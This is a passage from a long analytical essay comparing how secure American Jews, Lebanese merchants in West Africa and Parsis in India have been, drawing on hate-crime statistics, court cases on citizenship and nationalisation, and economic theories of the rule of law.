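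The evidence on race is mixed. In a 1989 survey that Tom Smith analysed, Americans rated the social standing of 58 ethnic groups. European groups took nearly all the top places, and Jews came twentieth, above Poles and Russians, which fits Brodkin's view that being white helped. But among the thirty groups for which Smith had economic data, Jews ranked first in income, third in education and only fifteenth in standing, so being white had not removed a penalty for being Jewish. Jews' rating had risen by 17.8 per cent since 1965, while the average for all groups rose by 8.8 per cent, so roughly half of their gain may reflect growing tolerance in general. The gain also came after the alliance between Jews and black Americans had begun to break down in the late 1960s, so it did not depend on that alliance lasting.

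Other democracies went through something similar. Cohen (2024) notes in *(In)stability in American public attitudes toward Jews* that decades of polls show high regard for Jews in Western Europe as well as North America, so causes specific to the United States, such as its veterans' benefits, are unlikely to be the main ones. Most plausibly, the war and its aftermath quickly made antisemitism disreputable, and it stayed that way because non-Jews shared colleges, offices and suburbs with Jews for decades.

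Zenner considers the conditions that the sociologist Stanislav Andreski thought had fed antisemitism in Poland. Some of them were also present in the United States. Jews were richer than average, and they competed with other Americans for jobs and college places. But the country was not becoming poorer, intermarriage blurred the line between Jews and Christians, and Americans mostly saw the competition as one between individuals. Zenner writes that even during the Arab oil embargo of 1973, much of the anger that might have fallen on Jews went to the countries that had cut off the oil.

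### Attacks since 1945

White supremacists, many of whom blamed Jews for desegregation, bombed or tried to bomb several synagogues and Jewish centres in the South in 1957 and 1958. In the largest explosion, about fifty sticks of dynamite wrecked part of Atlanta's oldest synagogue one night in October 1958, but nobody was hurt. President Eisenhower and the city's mayor condemned the bombing at once, a quicker response than Bombay's Parsis got in 1874. Police arrested five men, but only one stood trial, and he was acquitted.

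Crowds have been a smaller danger than lone attackers. During the riots in black neighbourhoods in the 1960s, looters emptied and burned many Jewish-owned shops. Some writers called this a pogrom. Others thought people looted the shops because they were nearby, whoever owned them, and Zenner considered the question open. The violence in Crown Heights, Brooklyn, in August 1991 was more clearly aimed at Jews. After a car in a Hasidic leader's motorcade killed a black child, crowds attacked Jews and their homes for three days. A group of young men surrounded a Jewish student, Yankel Rosenbaum, and one of them stabbed him to death. A state inquiry later faulted the police for reacting too slowly.

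The deadliest attack came in October 2018, when a gunman who blamed Jews for helping refugees killed eleven worshippers at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. A federal jury sentenced him to death in 2023. In 2019 attackers killed Jews at a synagogue near San Diego and at a kosher grocery in Jersey City.

The next killings came in 2025, during the war in Gaza. In May a gunman killed two employees of the Israeli embassy outside the Capital Jewish Museum in Washington. In June, in Boulder, Colorado, a man threw firebombs at people calling for the release of Israeli hostages, and an 82-year-old woman later died of her injuries. In April an arsonist had also set fire to the official residence of Pennsylvania's Jewish governor, Josh Shapiro, while his family was inside. In 2026 there were attacks in Jackson, Mississippi, and, on 12 March, at Temple Israel in West Bloomfield, Michigan, where emergency crews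 responded to reports of an active shooter.

### How the FBI, the ADL and the AJC measure antisemitism

Three organisations publish the figures that most people cite, and each measures something different. The FBI counts hate crimes. Its *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) explains that the totals depend on what police agencies submit, so they leave out crimes that victims never report or that police don't record as hate crimes. They also leave out insults and other lawful acts.

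The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish organisation that fights antisemitism, counts antisemitic assaults, vandalism and harassment, whether criminal or not. Its largest source is direct reports from victims. The ADL's *Audit of Antisemitic Incidents 2025* includes an incident if the circumstances suggest hostility to Jews, or if a reasonable person could conclude that someone picked out the victims for being Jewish. Since October 2023 the audit has also included certain expressions of opposition to Zionism, the movement for a Jewish state, and of support for violent resistance to Israel. The ADL argues that these amount to an attack on the great majority of American Jews, whose identity includes a tie to Israel.

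Critics, including some anti-Zionist Jews, think that rule is too broad. Aryeh Tuchman once led the ADL centre that produces the audit and now works for the Nexus Project, which favours a narrower definition of antisemitism. Crary (2026) reports in *Campus antisemitism really was that bad, and it peaked in 2024* that Tuchman believes the ADL's approach comes from genuine concern but wants room for other approaches.

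For its *State of Antisemitism in America 2025 Report*, the American Jewish Committee (AJC), an advocacy group, had a polling firm interview 1,222 Jewish adults in the autumn of 2025. A survey can pick up incidents that nobody reported, but it relies on people's memories and their own idea of what was antisemitic.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Jewish hate crimes in FBI data | 1,938 | 1,528 |
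| All incidents, ADL | 9,354 | 6,274 |
| Campus incidents, ADL | 1,694 | 583 |
| Assaults with a deadly weapon, ADL | 23 | 32 |
| Jews who think Jews are less secure than a year earlier, AJC | 73% | 66% |
| Jews who changed their behaviour out of fear, AJC | 56% | 55% |

Both counts of incidents fell in 2025 but stayed high. According to Jewish Insider (2026), 2025 was the third-worst year in the FBI's records, and Jews were the targets of nearly two-thirds of religious hate crimes. The FBI's total is about one reported crime for every 4,900 Jews. JNS's *Hate crimes down 7% nationwide from 2024-25* (2026) gives a partial count of 829 anti-Jewish hate crimes for 2026, with many police agencies still to report for the summer. A crude adjustment for the missing data suggests a yearly rate close to that of 2025.

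Much of the fall in the ADL's total comes from the disputed category, incidents tied to Israel or Zionism. Their number fell by almost half, and their share of the total fell from 58 per cent in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025. All other incidents fell by only about 12 per cent. The ADL's total therefore overstates how much ordinary antisemitism eased in 2025, and for the same reason it probably overstated the surge after October 2023. Assaults are harder to dispute. The ADL counted 203 in 2025, the most since its records began in 1979. The FBI recorded 162, 50 of them aggravated, according to The Jerusalem Post.

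The AJC's survey suggests a far larger number of assaults. In the survey, 31 per cent of Jews said they had been the target of an antisemitic incident in the past year, usually a remark in person or online, and 3 per cent said an attacker had physically touched them. Taken at face value, that 3 per cent represents well over 100,000 people, hundreds of times the number of assaults in either count. Under-reporting explains part of the gap, since 77 per cent of those targeted had reported nothing. But the survey is a better guide to how Jews feel than to how many were attacked, because 3 per cent of the sample is fewer than forty people, and the result would change a good deal if a few of them had misjudged the date or counted a shove in a crowd.

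### Is the secure period ending?

Franklin Foer argued in the Atlantic in 2024 that a golden age for American Jews was ending because hostility was growing on both the left and the right. Leaders of the large Jewish organisations are also alarmed. Deutch (2025), the AJC's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that antisemitism had "reached a tipping point" and threatened Jews' freedoms. Jonathan Greenblatt of the ADL said that numbers that would have been shocking five years earlier "are now our floor". The strongest evidence for their view is the violence. Attackers killed Jews in 2018, 2019 and 2025, and assaults reached a record in a year when total incidents fell by a third. Fear has also changed how people live. In the AJC's survey, 41 per cent had avoided wearing or displaying things that would identify them as Jewish, and 17 per cent had considered leaving the country in the past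 five years because of antisemitism.

There are good reasons to doubt that the period is ending. The total number of incidents fell in 2025, and opinion polls have shown high regard for Jews for decades. Only 7 per cent of Jews in the AJC's survey said that anyone had excluded them from a professional, social, political or other group for being Jewish, which suggests far less exclusion than under the quotas and club bans of 1945. Similar warnings were made decades ago. In 1991 Tom Smith described concern that American antisemitism was merely dormant and could return in full. Around the same time, Tobin observed in *Jewish Perceptions of Antisemitism and Antisemitic Perceptions About Jews* that polls of non-Jews showed prejudice falling while many Jews reported experiencing it.

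Both sides can be right about their own evidence, because a few violent people can kill more Jews than before while most Americans still like Jews. But the polls are less reassuring than they look, because some respondents answer politely or give opinions about groups they have never thought about. Cohen notes that researchers know little about the size of either problem. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that American Jews face more danger from individuals than they did twenty years ago, which is a narrower claim than Foer's.

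The state has not persecuted American Jews. No law has excluded them from a trade, no official has confiscated their businesses, and nobody in power has proposed to expel them. Federal grants help synagogues pay for guards and cameras, and in August 2026 the two senators who lead the Senate Bipartisan Task Force for Combating Antisemitism, a Democrat and a Republican, jointly condemned the year's hate crimes. But 62 per cent of American Jews in the AJC's survey disapproved of President Trump's response to antisemitism, and his administration's pressure on universities to curb protests is controversial. Still, 63 per cent thought the police were effective in protecting Jews.

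Since the 1960s at the latest, Jews in the United States have not faced expropriation, expulsion or legal exclusion. The violence against them has come from private attackers, whom the authorities usually pursued. The government has not collapsed in that time. The nearest thing to a severe test came earlier, during the Depression, when hostility to Jews rose sharply, but the courts and police kept working and no wave of pogroms followed.

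## How secure have Lebanese merchants been in West Africa?

The first members of West Africa's Lebanese trading community arrived from the Ottoman Empire in the 1860s. Many families have lived and done business in the region for generations, usually without full citizenship. West African governments have treated them much worse than the United States has treated Jews since 1945. Sierra Leone and Liberia restricted citizenship by race, and Ghana took over some Lebanese companies.

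### From peddlers to middlemen

The migrants left Mount Lebanon after a silkworm crisis damaged its main industry and a civil war broke out in 1860. Later, young men also left to avoid the Ottoman army. Most travelled through Marseille, hoping to reach America. Akyeampong (2006) writes in *Race, Identity and Citizenship in Black Africa* that the first to land at Dakar, in Senegal, seem to have come by mistake or been tricked by ship owners. Others could not afford the Atlantic crossing. As late as the 1940s, one emigrant bound for Senegal said he was going to the part of "Amerka" under French rule, where it was very hot and the people were black.

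European trading companies at the ports wanted crops from the interior, but their staff would not accept the hardship and low pay of buying them there, and the companies distrusted African agents. Lebanese peddlers took the job. They followed the railways and later the lorry roads inland, bought crops from farmers in small lots and sold them in bulk to exporters. They also divided imported goods into quantities villagers could afford. *The Lebanese Community in the Ivory Coast*, by the political scientist Didier Bigo, describes how they lent farmers money before the harvest in return for a claim on the crop. When many European agents left Ivory Coast in 1940, Lebanese traders there began to import and export for themselves.

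All this fits Bonacich's description of a middleman minority, except that she thought such groups met hostility because they planned to go home. Akyeampong argues that the Lebanese came to stay. When Lebanese nationality became available in the mid-1920s, only 22 people applied for it in Sierra Leone, which had about 730 Lebanese. He grants that concerns about holding two nationalities may have deterred some. Many chiefs and educated Africans worried about signs that the Lebanese were settling, such as bringing over wives and children.

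| Country | Early number | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | about 100 (1900) | 15,000 to 30,000 (2006) |
| Sierra Leone | 729 (1924) | 30,000 (1984); 3,000 (2022) |
| Ghana | 570 (1931) | 12,000 (1969); 3,000 (about 2001) |
| Nigeria | 419 (1931) | 30,000 to 100,000 (recent) |
| Ivory Coast | 243 (1930) | 7,000 (1965); 85,000 to 100,000 (late 1980s) |

Early counts of Lebanese in Ghana and Nigeria include Syrians, and later counts are rough everywhere. French magazines claimed in 1986 that Ivory Coast had 200,000 to 300,000 Lebanese, and people still repeat the higher number. A customs official told Bigo that someone had reached it by multiplying all airport arrivals by four or five to allow for dependants, without subtracting the people who had moved on to other countries.

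The community is also less uniformly rich than its reputation suggests. Bigo put the big industrialists, property developers and owners of chains at under 10 per cent of the Lebanese in Ivory Coast. Most of the rest ran small shops or worked for wages, often for other Lebanese.

### The 1919 riots in Freetown

The worst early violence came in July 1919 in Freetown, the capital of British Sierra Leone, when crowds attacked the shops of "Syrians", as people then called the Lebanese. According to Akyeampong, the Creoles, largely descendants of freed slaves, blamed the Lebanese for the high price of rice. Creole traders had also lost the rice and kola-nut trades to them. The British authorities took the Lebanese into protective custody.

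Traders were only partly to blame for the price of rice. Cole, in *Sierra Leone and World War 1*, attributes the shortage to hoarding by traders, smuggling across the frontier, requisitioning by the army and a famine that year. The rioters nevertheless attacked the Lebanese, so the harm was clearly aimed at them as a group.

Some educated Africans shared the crowds' hostility. In March 1920 the National Congress of British West Africa, founded by educated Africans from the four British colonies, called for the Syrians' repatriation as "undesirables". In 1955 a general strike in Freetown turned into a riot, and looters emptied many Lebanese shops. They also looted the shops of the Fula, a West African people, so some of the anger was at shopkeepers of any origin.

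### John Akar's case in Sierra Leone

When Sierra Leone became independent in April 1961, its constitution gave citizenship to people of any race who had been born there, so long as a parent or grandparent had been too, and many Lebanese qualified. Less than a year later, parliament restricted citizenship by birth to people "of negro African descent", which it defined as having a father and paternal grandfather of African origin, and backdated the change to independence day. A second amendment, also backdated, exempted the new rule from the constitution's ban on discrimination. The Sierra Leone Daily Mail's *The History and Evolution of Racism and Discrimination in Sierra Leone* (2012) attributes the change to the coming election of 1962, in which the new rule kept Lebanese and mixed-race candidates off the ballot.

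One of the people affected was John Akar, who had composed the music of the national anthem. His mother was a black Sierra Leonean. His father was Lebanese by descent but had never seen Lebanon, and neither had Akar. Under the new rules he could apply to register as a citizen, but he could not stand for election for 25 years after registering unless he had served that long in the armed forces or public service.

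Akar sued. The lawyer J. P. W. B. McAuslan set out the arguments in a note on *John Joseph Akar v. Attorney-General* (1968). In October 1967 the chief justice struck down both amendments. He held that parliament was using a law about citizenship to decide who could stand for election, which the bill of rights did not allow, and that a constitutional amendment had to be an improvement. The Court of Appeal reversed him in April 1968. It held that Akar had never legally been a citizen by birth, because the amendments applied from the first day of independence, and so he had lost nothing. It also held that judges could not question parliament's power to backdate laws.

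McAuslan thought the amendments were plainly discriminatory, but he agreed with the appeal judges that backdating had put them beyond challenge. He warned that if judges claimed the power to overrule constitutional amendments, governments would appoint judges who supported them.

Akar then appealed to London, where the Privy Council, still Sierra Leone's highest court, ruled for him by a majority on 30 June 1969. It was the second of three courts to rule in his favour. But Sierra Leone ended such appeals when it became a republic in 1971, and in 1973 parliament passed a new Citizenship Act that kept the racial test. The journalist Umaru Fofana writes in *Challenging Sierra Leone's racist citizenship law* (2016) that President Siaka Stevens pushed the act through to keep Akar out of parliament. Akar moved to Jamaica and died in 1975.

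The racial test remained in law after his death. *The complexities of citizenship among Lebanese immigrants in Sierra Leone* (Beydoun, 2013) traces it through the laws of 1973 and 1976, the constitution of 1991 and an amendment of 2006. The 2006 amendment let mothers as well as fathers pass on citizenship by birth, which helped people with a black Sierra Leonean mother. Lebanese with no African ancestors still had to naturalise, however long their families had lived there. Fofana met Tommy Bamin, who refused to naturalise because he had been born in Sierra Leone, had never been to Lebanon and spoke no Arabic. *The Law and Citizenship in Sierra Leone* (Koroma, 2021) reported that in 2021 some Lebanese were still complaining about their citizenship rights.

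The Lebanese kept their businesses despite being excluded from politics. Later laws limited what land non-citizens could buy, but those who already owned property in and around Freetown kept it. Beydoun describes the Lebanese as economically privileged and politically isolated. They put more effort into business, acquired several nationalities and sometimes got passports through corrupt officials.

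### Liberia's older ban

Liberia's rule is harsher than Sierra Leone's, but it was not aimed at the Lebanese, who first arrived decades after it was written. Black settlers from the United States founded the country, and their constitution of 1847 reserved citizenship for "persons of colour" and land for citizens. The present constitution, in force since 1986, still allows only people of "Negro descent" to become citizens, even by naturalisation, and only citizens to own land. President George Weah called the racial clause racist in 2018 and asked for its repeal, but it was still in force when he left office.

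Lebanese merchants have nevertheless run many of the larger shops and hotels in Monrovia, the capital, on land leased from Liberians. A leaseholder can make good profits but has little protection when the lease ends, because the landlord may keep the land and any buildings on it. Lebanese families in Liberia cannot use their savings to buy the kind of property that Parsis own in Bombay.

### Ghana's expulsions and seizures

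The Lebanese did worse in Ghana than in Sierra Leone, although Ghana let some of them become citizens. During the coup of 1966, attackers damaged several Lebanese properties, including a factory whose owner was a Ghanaian citizen. In 1969 the new government of Kofi Busia turned against Omar Captan, a cinema owner who had lived in the country for 35 years. Captan had lent his house for a meeting of an opposition party led by an old friend, but had stayed away in the hope of seeming neutral. The outgoing government had apparently approved his citizenship, and he had paid the fee, but Busia's government refused him and ordered him to leave. Captan challenged the order in court and lost. He left for Lagos in February 1970 and died in 1971.

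That November Busia issued the Aliens Compliance Order, which gave foreigners without residence permits two weeks to obtain one or leave. The mass expulsion that followed mostly drove out Nigerians and other West Africans. Akyeampong says two-thirds of Ghana's 12,000 Lebanese left as well, but he cites no source for either number, and 12,000 looks high beside the 570 counted in 1931. The evidence of long-term decline is better, since Ghana had only about 3,000 Lebanese residents at the start of this century.

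An act of 1970 then reserved for Ghanaians any business with a turnover of 500,000 cedis or less, about $185,000 at the exchange rate of the early 1970s. Richer Lebanese could get around the act by expanding beyond that limit. Anis Halabi, who had sold hunting ammunition and then car parts, opened a leather factory and later made roofing sheets. Small shopkeepers without the capital for a factory could not do the same.

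Some Lebanese found protection in court. In *Shalabi and Another v. The Attorney-General* (1971), the High Court in Accra heard the case of two partners in a transport firm who had been born to Lebanese parents in the Gold Coast, now Ghana. They had given up British nationality and become Ghanaians under a 1967 decree. In 1969 the government narrowed that decree, backdated the change and told them they were Lebanese. The government's lawyer argued that a ruling for the partners would leave the country with many citizens it obviously did not want. The judge answered that this might sound all right on a political platform but was irrelevant in court, and he ruled that the partners were still Ghanaians.

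Soldiers overthrew Busia less than two months after that ruling. In June 1979 another coup brought Flight-Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings to power. He had accused the Syrians and Lebanese of growing rich by "nefarious activities" while ordinary Ghanaians went hungry, and the public had applauded when the prosecutor repeated his words at Rawlings's trial for an earlier coup attempt. In less than four months his government nationalised the Aschkar and Fattal groups of companies, deported 23 Lebanese and took away the citizenship of dozens more. Akyeampong found that many of those who lost their citizenship had stayed on with temporary permission and that their status was still unresolved in 2006.

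Many Africans suffered more than the Lebanese did under Rawlings. His government shot three former heads of state, and soldiers demolished the main market in Accra, where most of the traders were African women. But the citizenship decree and an order for non-African immigrants to register targeted the Lebanese and Indians. The previous government had already accused the Fattal group of fraud and begun to nationalise parts of it, which gave the seizures a specific pretext. Some of the charges may have been true. Even so, two company groups lost their businesses under a government that ruled by decree, which counts as expropriation unless they received fair compensation.

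### Forced sales in Nigeria

People in colonial Nigeria resented the Lebanese for much the same reasons as people elsewhere did, but Misra (2018), in *Public reaction to the Lebanese presence in Nigeria during the colonial period*, found that the Lebanese there suffered none of the physical violence seen in Sierra Leone and Ghana.

Lebanese merchants in Nigeria lost more from the indigenisation decrees, which transferred businesses from foreigners to Nigerians. The decree of 1972 reserved 22 lines of business for Nigerians, including most retail trade, road haulage, baking and cinemas, and required Nigerian part-ownership in others. A second decree extended the list in 1977. The rules covered all foreigners, but Lebanese and Indians were especially exposed because so many worked in the reserved trades. Some became Nigerian citizens, some put their shares in the names of Nigerian partners,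 and others moved into manufacturing. Owners who sold received money, which makes the decrees milder than the nationalisations in Ghana, but anyone who has to sell by a fixed date is likely to get a poor price. Nigeria abolished the restrictions in 1995.

Lebanese merchants seem to have faced less upheaval in Senegal than in any of these countries. Several Lebanese there, especially in transport, became citizens in the 1960s. The government later pressed applicants to give up their Lebanese nationality first, which demanded loyalty but did not bar them from citizenship.

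### Ivory Coast from welcome to attack

For about 25 years after independence in 1960, Ivory Coast was the safest large refuge for the Lebanese. The French had expelled 61 of them between 1928 and 1938, after poorer white traders complained about unfair competition and poor hygiene. President Félix Houphouët-Boigny did not expel anyone or nationalise anything, and traders moved in from Ghana, Guinea and Mali. Bigo writes that the Lebanese there did not fear pogroms or expulsion as the Indians of East Africa did. After civil war began in Lebanon in 1975, each weekly flight from Beirut brought about 400 refugees.

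Akyeampong, drawing on a 1999 study by the historian Chris Bierwirth, reports that only about 10 per cent of the Lebanese in Côte d'Ivoire had become citizens by 2000, and that other Ivorians still regarded even these citizens as strangers who should stay out of politics. The Library of Congress' *The Levantine Community* says that "many" held citizenship in the late 1980s. Both statements can be true, because a tenth of such a large community is several thousand people.

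The welcome cooled in the mid-1980s, as the refugees kept coming and the boom in cocoa and coffee ended. Some Lebanese middlemen collected farmers' crops and fled abroad without paying, and the main Lebanese association proposed that the whole community refund the farmers. Politicians blamed the Lebanese for a fall in cocoa prices that had begun on the world market. Bigo reports that looters robbed Lebanese shops while the police did nothing. He also describes more personal grievances, against employers who had their African workers searched for stolen goods and against young Lebanese men who pursued Ivorian women but refused to marry them.

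In 1992 and 1996 the authorities carried out tax sweeps against Lebanese businesses. Many of these traders did evade tax, and collecting unpaid tax is not expropriation. Bigo describes some who openly carried suitcases of cash to bribe customs officers, but he also found that French and Ivorian businesses cheated customs on a similar scale, less conspicuously. Singling out one of several guilty groups is still discrimination, and it leaves that group's property dependent on official goodwill.

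The Lebanese fared worse once the country split politically. In November 2004, after French forces destroyed the Ivorian air force, nationalist crowds in Abidjan, the largest city, attacked white foreigners and Lebanese. Thousands fled. The 2010 election led to the next attacks. President Laurent Gbagbo refused to give way to the winner, Alassane Ouattara, and Lebanon's ambassador was one of only two foreign ambassadors at Gbagbo's inauguration, so many of Ouattara's supporters decided that the Lebanese had sided with Gbagbo. By the time Gbagbo fell in April 2011, looters had hit many Lebanese businesses, and some Lebanese had been beaten or murdered, as Bramoullé and Morault mention.

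The fighting killed about 3,000 people, nearly all of them Africans, and looters robbed shops of every kind. Some of what happened to the Lebanese in 2011 was therefore a danger any shop owner faces when the police disappear. But the anger over the ambassador made people targets for being Lebanese.

### Flight from wars and coups

Many Lebanese lost everything in wars that had little to do with them. In L'Orient Today's *Lebanese diaspora in Africa* (2023), Huda, whose family had owned diamond mines, restaurants and gyms, recalls escaping on foot from Sierra Leone as a child, stepping over bodies in the street. Someone later threw an explosive into the family's house, and she says that fighters kidnapped other Lebanese. The article dates her escape to May 1997, the month of a military coup, but she remembers that it was Ramadan, which better fits the rebel attack on Freetown in January 1999.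 The civil war killed about 50,000 people. Its fighters robbed rich people of any origin, although a Lebanese name was probably a good sign that someone had diamonds or cash.

Hussein Hijazi's family left Ivory Coast in 2002, when he was 13. His father had Ivorian friends, and soldiers drove the family to the airport in military trucks. The family had kept its savings in a cupboard at home because it could not rely on the banks, and Hijazi carried more than $20,000 of it out in a Spiderman backpack. Nadia Youssef fled Niger with her husband and small daughter after the coup of July 2023. Niger had no Lebanese embassy, so they paid a driver to take them to Ivory Coast, a journey of more than thirty hours.

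These three families got out alive, but their stories are not a fair sample, because a reporter in Beirut meets only those who escaped. The stories do show that the Lebanese relied on cash, friends and somewhere else to go when a state collapsed. Akyeampong notes that Lebanese firms in Ghana often invest in neighbouring countries as insurance, and that an owner whose business fails tends to try again in one of them instead of returning to Lebanon.

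### Residence without membership

Few of these communities have gone fifty years without violence, expropriation or expulsion. Those in Ivory Coast suffered targeted attacks in 2004 and 2011. Ghana's last known seizures were in 1979 and Nigeria's second round of forced sales began in 1977, so both countries fall slightly short of fifty years. Sierra Leone comes closer on violence, if the civil war is counted as harm to the whole population rather than to the Lebanese in particular, but it fails on legal exclusion, as does Liberia. Only Senegal may meet every criterion.

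The Lebanese have also faced much harder tests than the Parsis or American Jews. Sierra Leone's economy was ruined and its government collapsed at the same time, yet the Lebanese there did not suffer a massacre like the one in Zanzibar in 1964. Most of them seem to have left, though, and if the rough estimates are close to right, their number has fallen by about nine-tenths since the 1980s. Those who stayed or returned went back to trading, so the Lebanese remained a presence in business there.

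The Lebanese have long been allowed to live and make money in countries that did not accept them as full members. The permission was often generous, but a new government could cancel it, as Busia did to Captan. Gabby Mattouk, a businessman whose family has been in Ghana for four generations, told a public meeting in Accra in 2001 that when he talks about politics, his lifelong Ghanaian friends reply, "This is not your country, reserve your comments to yourself." Before the 2004 election, some Lebanese urged him to run for parliament, but others were so nervous about the idea that they all dropped it.

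## Does the rule of law explain their security?

Parsis in independent India and Jews in the United States held their property by right, under laws that also covered their neighbours, and they could enforce that right against the government in court. The Lebanese in West Africa, by contrast, lived there by permission. That difference might explain why the Parsis and Jews were safer.

For most of history, prosperous minorities lived under what Finley and Koyama (2016), in *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, call identity rules, whose content or enforcement depends on who a person is, rather than general rules, which apply to everybody in the same way. In the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of mostly German lands under an elected emperor, Jews could lend openly at interest while Christians could not, and rulers taxed the profits. Jews were safe as long as protecting them was profitable. When the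 Black Death arrived in 1348 and crowds attacked Jews, the emperor protected those in Prague, his capital. But a ruler had less reason to protect Jews if he might lose the tax on them to a rival. Finley and Koyama scored the severity of each town's persecution from 1 to 5 and found it worse where bishops, archbishops or self-governing cities contested the emperor's authority.

### Why a government would keep its word

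A general rule protects a minority only if the government obeys it. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when people can believe it because whoever made it would lose by breaking it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, used the example of a loan to a king to explain the problem. The king promises to repay with interest, but once he has the money nobody can force him to. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for it, three years after his death.

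A king who expects to borrow again has some reason to repay his lenders. He loses that reason if he finds a richer lender, or if a war threatens his throne and he stops caring about future loans. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale.

After the revolution of 1688, the English crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its debts and could no longer dismiss judges at will. The English had also removed two kings within forty years, so William III knew what might happen if he ignored these limits. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the government. Critics reply that English property had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century and that interest rates did not fall immediately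 after 1688. The revolution may have changed less than North and Weingast thought, but their account of what makes a promise believable could still be right.

Parliament's veto protected wealthy people because they had seats there, but English Jews could not sit in the House of Commons until 1858. A minority with little power of its own has to hope that other people will defend the rules that protect it.

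In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) use a model to explain why people might act against a wrong done to someone else. The model has one seller, who can cheat either of two buyers. Cheating is profitable if only the victim stops buying, but not if both buyers stop for one period. Buyers lose something by boycotting, and they disagree about what counts as cheating, so they need a public body such as a court to decide. Each buyer will join a boycott over a wrong done to the other if the court's rulings protect her own interests often enough to make up for that loss. The same reasoning applies to citizens and a ruler. Shopkeepers may resist the seizure of a stranger's shop because the rule that protects it also protects theirs.

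The model has a gap that matters for small minorities. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge in a footnote that the rules need to protect only the people who are essential to enforcing them. In the model, that means both buyers. In India, where Parsis are one citizen in 21,000, the majority doesn't need their help and could agree to protect one another without protecting them. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) had already described the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens in unequal positions. A ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with another, which then has little reason to object.

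General rules protect a small minority mainly by making the group hard to single out. A government that wants the group's property must either take everyone's, which makes many enemies, or write a rule that identifies the group.

### Property rights in India

India's 1950 constitution guarantees equality before the law, forbids the state to discriminate by religion and lets minorities run their own schools. At first it also made property a fundamental right, but Parliament soon began to weaken that right. A 1955 amendment stopped courts from ruling on whether the state paid adequate compensation for property it took.

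The nationalisation of Air India in 1953 shows how a general law could take a Parsi family's business without threatening Parsis. J. R. D. Tata had founded the company as Tata Airlines in 1932, and he objected strongly to losing it. But the law covered the other scheduled airlines too and compensated the owners. The government kept Tata as chairman of its international airline until 1978, and his family's group bought Air India back in 2022.

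A larger takeover followed in July 1969, when Indira Gandhi's government nationalised 14 banks, each with deposits of at least 500 million rupees. The list in Bryde (1970) includes the Central Bank of India, founded by a Parsi, but also Canara Bank and United Commercial Bank, founded by Hindus. Rustom Cavasjee Cooper, a Parsi who held shares in some of the banks, challenged the takeover, and another Parsi, Nani Palkhivala, argued his case.

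In *Rustom Cavasjee Cooper vs. Union of India* (1970), the Supreme Court of India struck down the nationalisation act by ten votes to one. The compensation left out the banks' goodwill, deducted some debts twice and came in securities that would not mature for at least ten years. The judges also found "flagrantly hostile discrimination" in a ban that kept the 14 nationalised banks out of banking while other Indian and foreign banks continued to operate. They did not decide whether choosing those 14 was itself unfair, because they lacked reliable data.

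Cooper's victory made the takeover more expensive but did not stop it. The president issued a new decree four days later, and according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Singaporean Who Took Indira Gandhi to Court*, the government paid shareholders 870 million rupees in three instalments. In 1971 Parliament again barred courts from questioning the amount paid. In 1978 it removed property from the list of fundamental rights, leaving only a promise that the state would not take property without the authority of a law, which a government with a majority can usually pass.

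The Parsis have remained secure in the 48 years since the 1978 amendment removed the fundamental right to property, which suggests that this right was not what protected them. The evidence is imperfect, because judges later held that the weaker clause that remained still normally requires compensation. The amendment also required the state, when it acquires the property of a minority's school, to pay enough that the community can still run schools. Parliament protected minority schools even while it was reducing everyone's property rights, which suggests goodwill as much as legal constraint.

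Courts also failed during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Gandhi suspended civil liberties. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that people detained without trial could not ask a court to free them. The government used its powers mainly against political opponents, and the Parsis as a group were unharmed, although Cooper moved to Singapore.

The experience of India's Sikhs is stronger evidence against a purely legal explanation. Like the Parsis, they were fairly prosperous and had the same constitution and courts. After Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards assassinated her in October 1984, mobs killed 2,733 Sikhs in Delhi by the official count, and politicians from the ruling party led some of the attackers. One of those politicians, Sajjan Kumar, did not receive a prison sentence for the killings until 2018. The courts may still have helped the Parsis, but equal rights on paper cannot explain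 why Parsis were safe and Sikhs were not.

### Laws against discrimination in the United States

The American laws that people usually credit with helping Jews mostly restricted private employers and businesses. In 1945 New York became the first state to ban discrimination in private employment on grounds of race, creed, colour or national origin, and set up a commission to hear complaints. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 introduced a similar ban nationally that also covered hotels and restaurants.

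The effect of these laws on Jews is hard to measure, partly because the American census does not record religion. The evidence for black workers is better. The economist William Collins compared states with and without such laws in *The Labor Market Impact of State-Level Anti-Discrimination Laws, 1940–1960* (2003). He found that laws passed in the 1940s had more effect than later ones, and that the effects were relatively small for black men and larger for black women. The laws probably opened some jobs to Jews as well, but they are unlikely to account for most of the improvement in Jews' position.

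The timing also suggests that attitudes changed before the law did. Open criticism of Jews had dropped sharply by 1950, when fewer than ten states had an enforceable fair-employment law, and Yale began easing its limits on Jewish students before the 1964 Civil Rights Act passed. The act exempts genuine private clubs, but most clubs stopped excluding Jews anyway. Some cities did later put pressure on them.

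In a separate study, Collins found that states with more union members, Jews and Catholics tended to pass these laws earlier. So the laws partly reflected the strength of people who already wanted them. They may still have mattered to a Jewish applicant whose employer would not have changed its hiring practices voluntarily.

Federal protection for Jews as an ethnic group came later still. In November 1982 vandals sprayed antisemitic slogans on the Shaare Tefila synagogue in Silver Spring, Maryland. The congregation sued under an 1866 law that gives all citizens the same right to hold property as white citizens. Two lower courts dismissed the claim because people no longer regarded Jews as a separate race. In *Shaare Tefila Congregation v. Cobb* (1987) the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court considered whom Congress had meant to protect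 and found that people in the 1860s considered Jews and Arabs distinct races. According to the Federalist Society's *The Landmark Case of Shaare Tefila v. Cobb*, this was the first time that groups sharing both ancestry and religion could use laws against racial discrimination.

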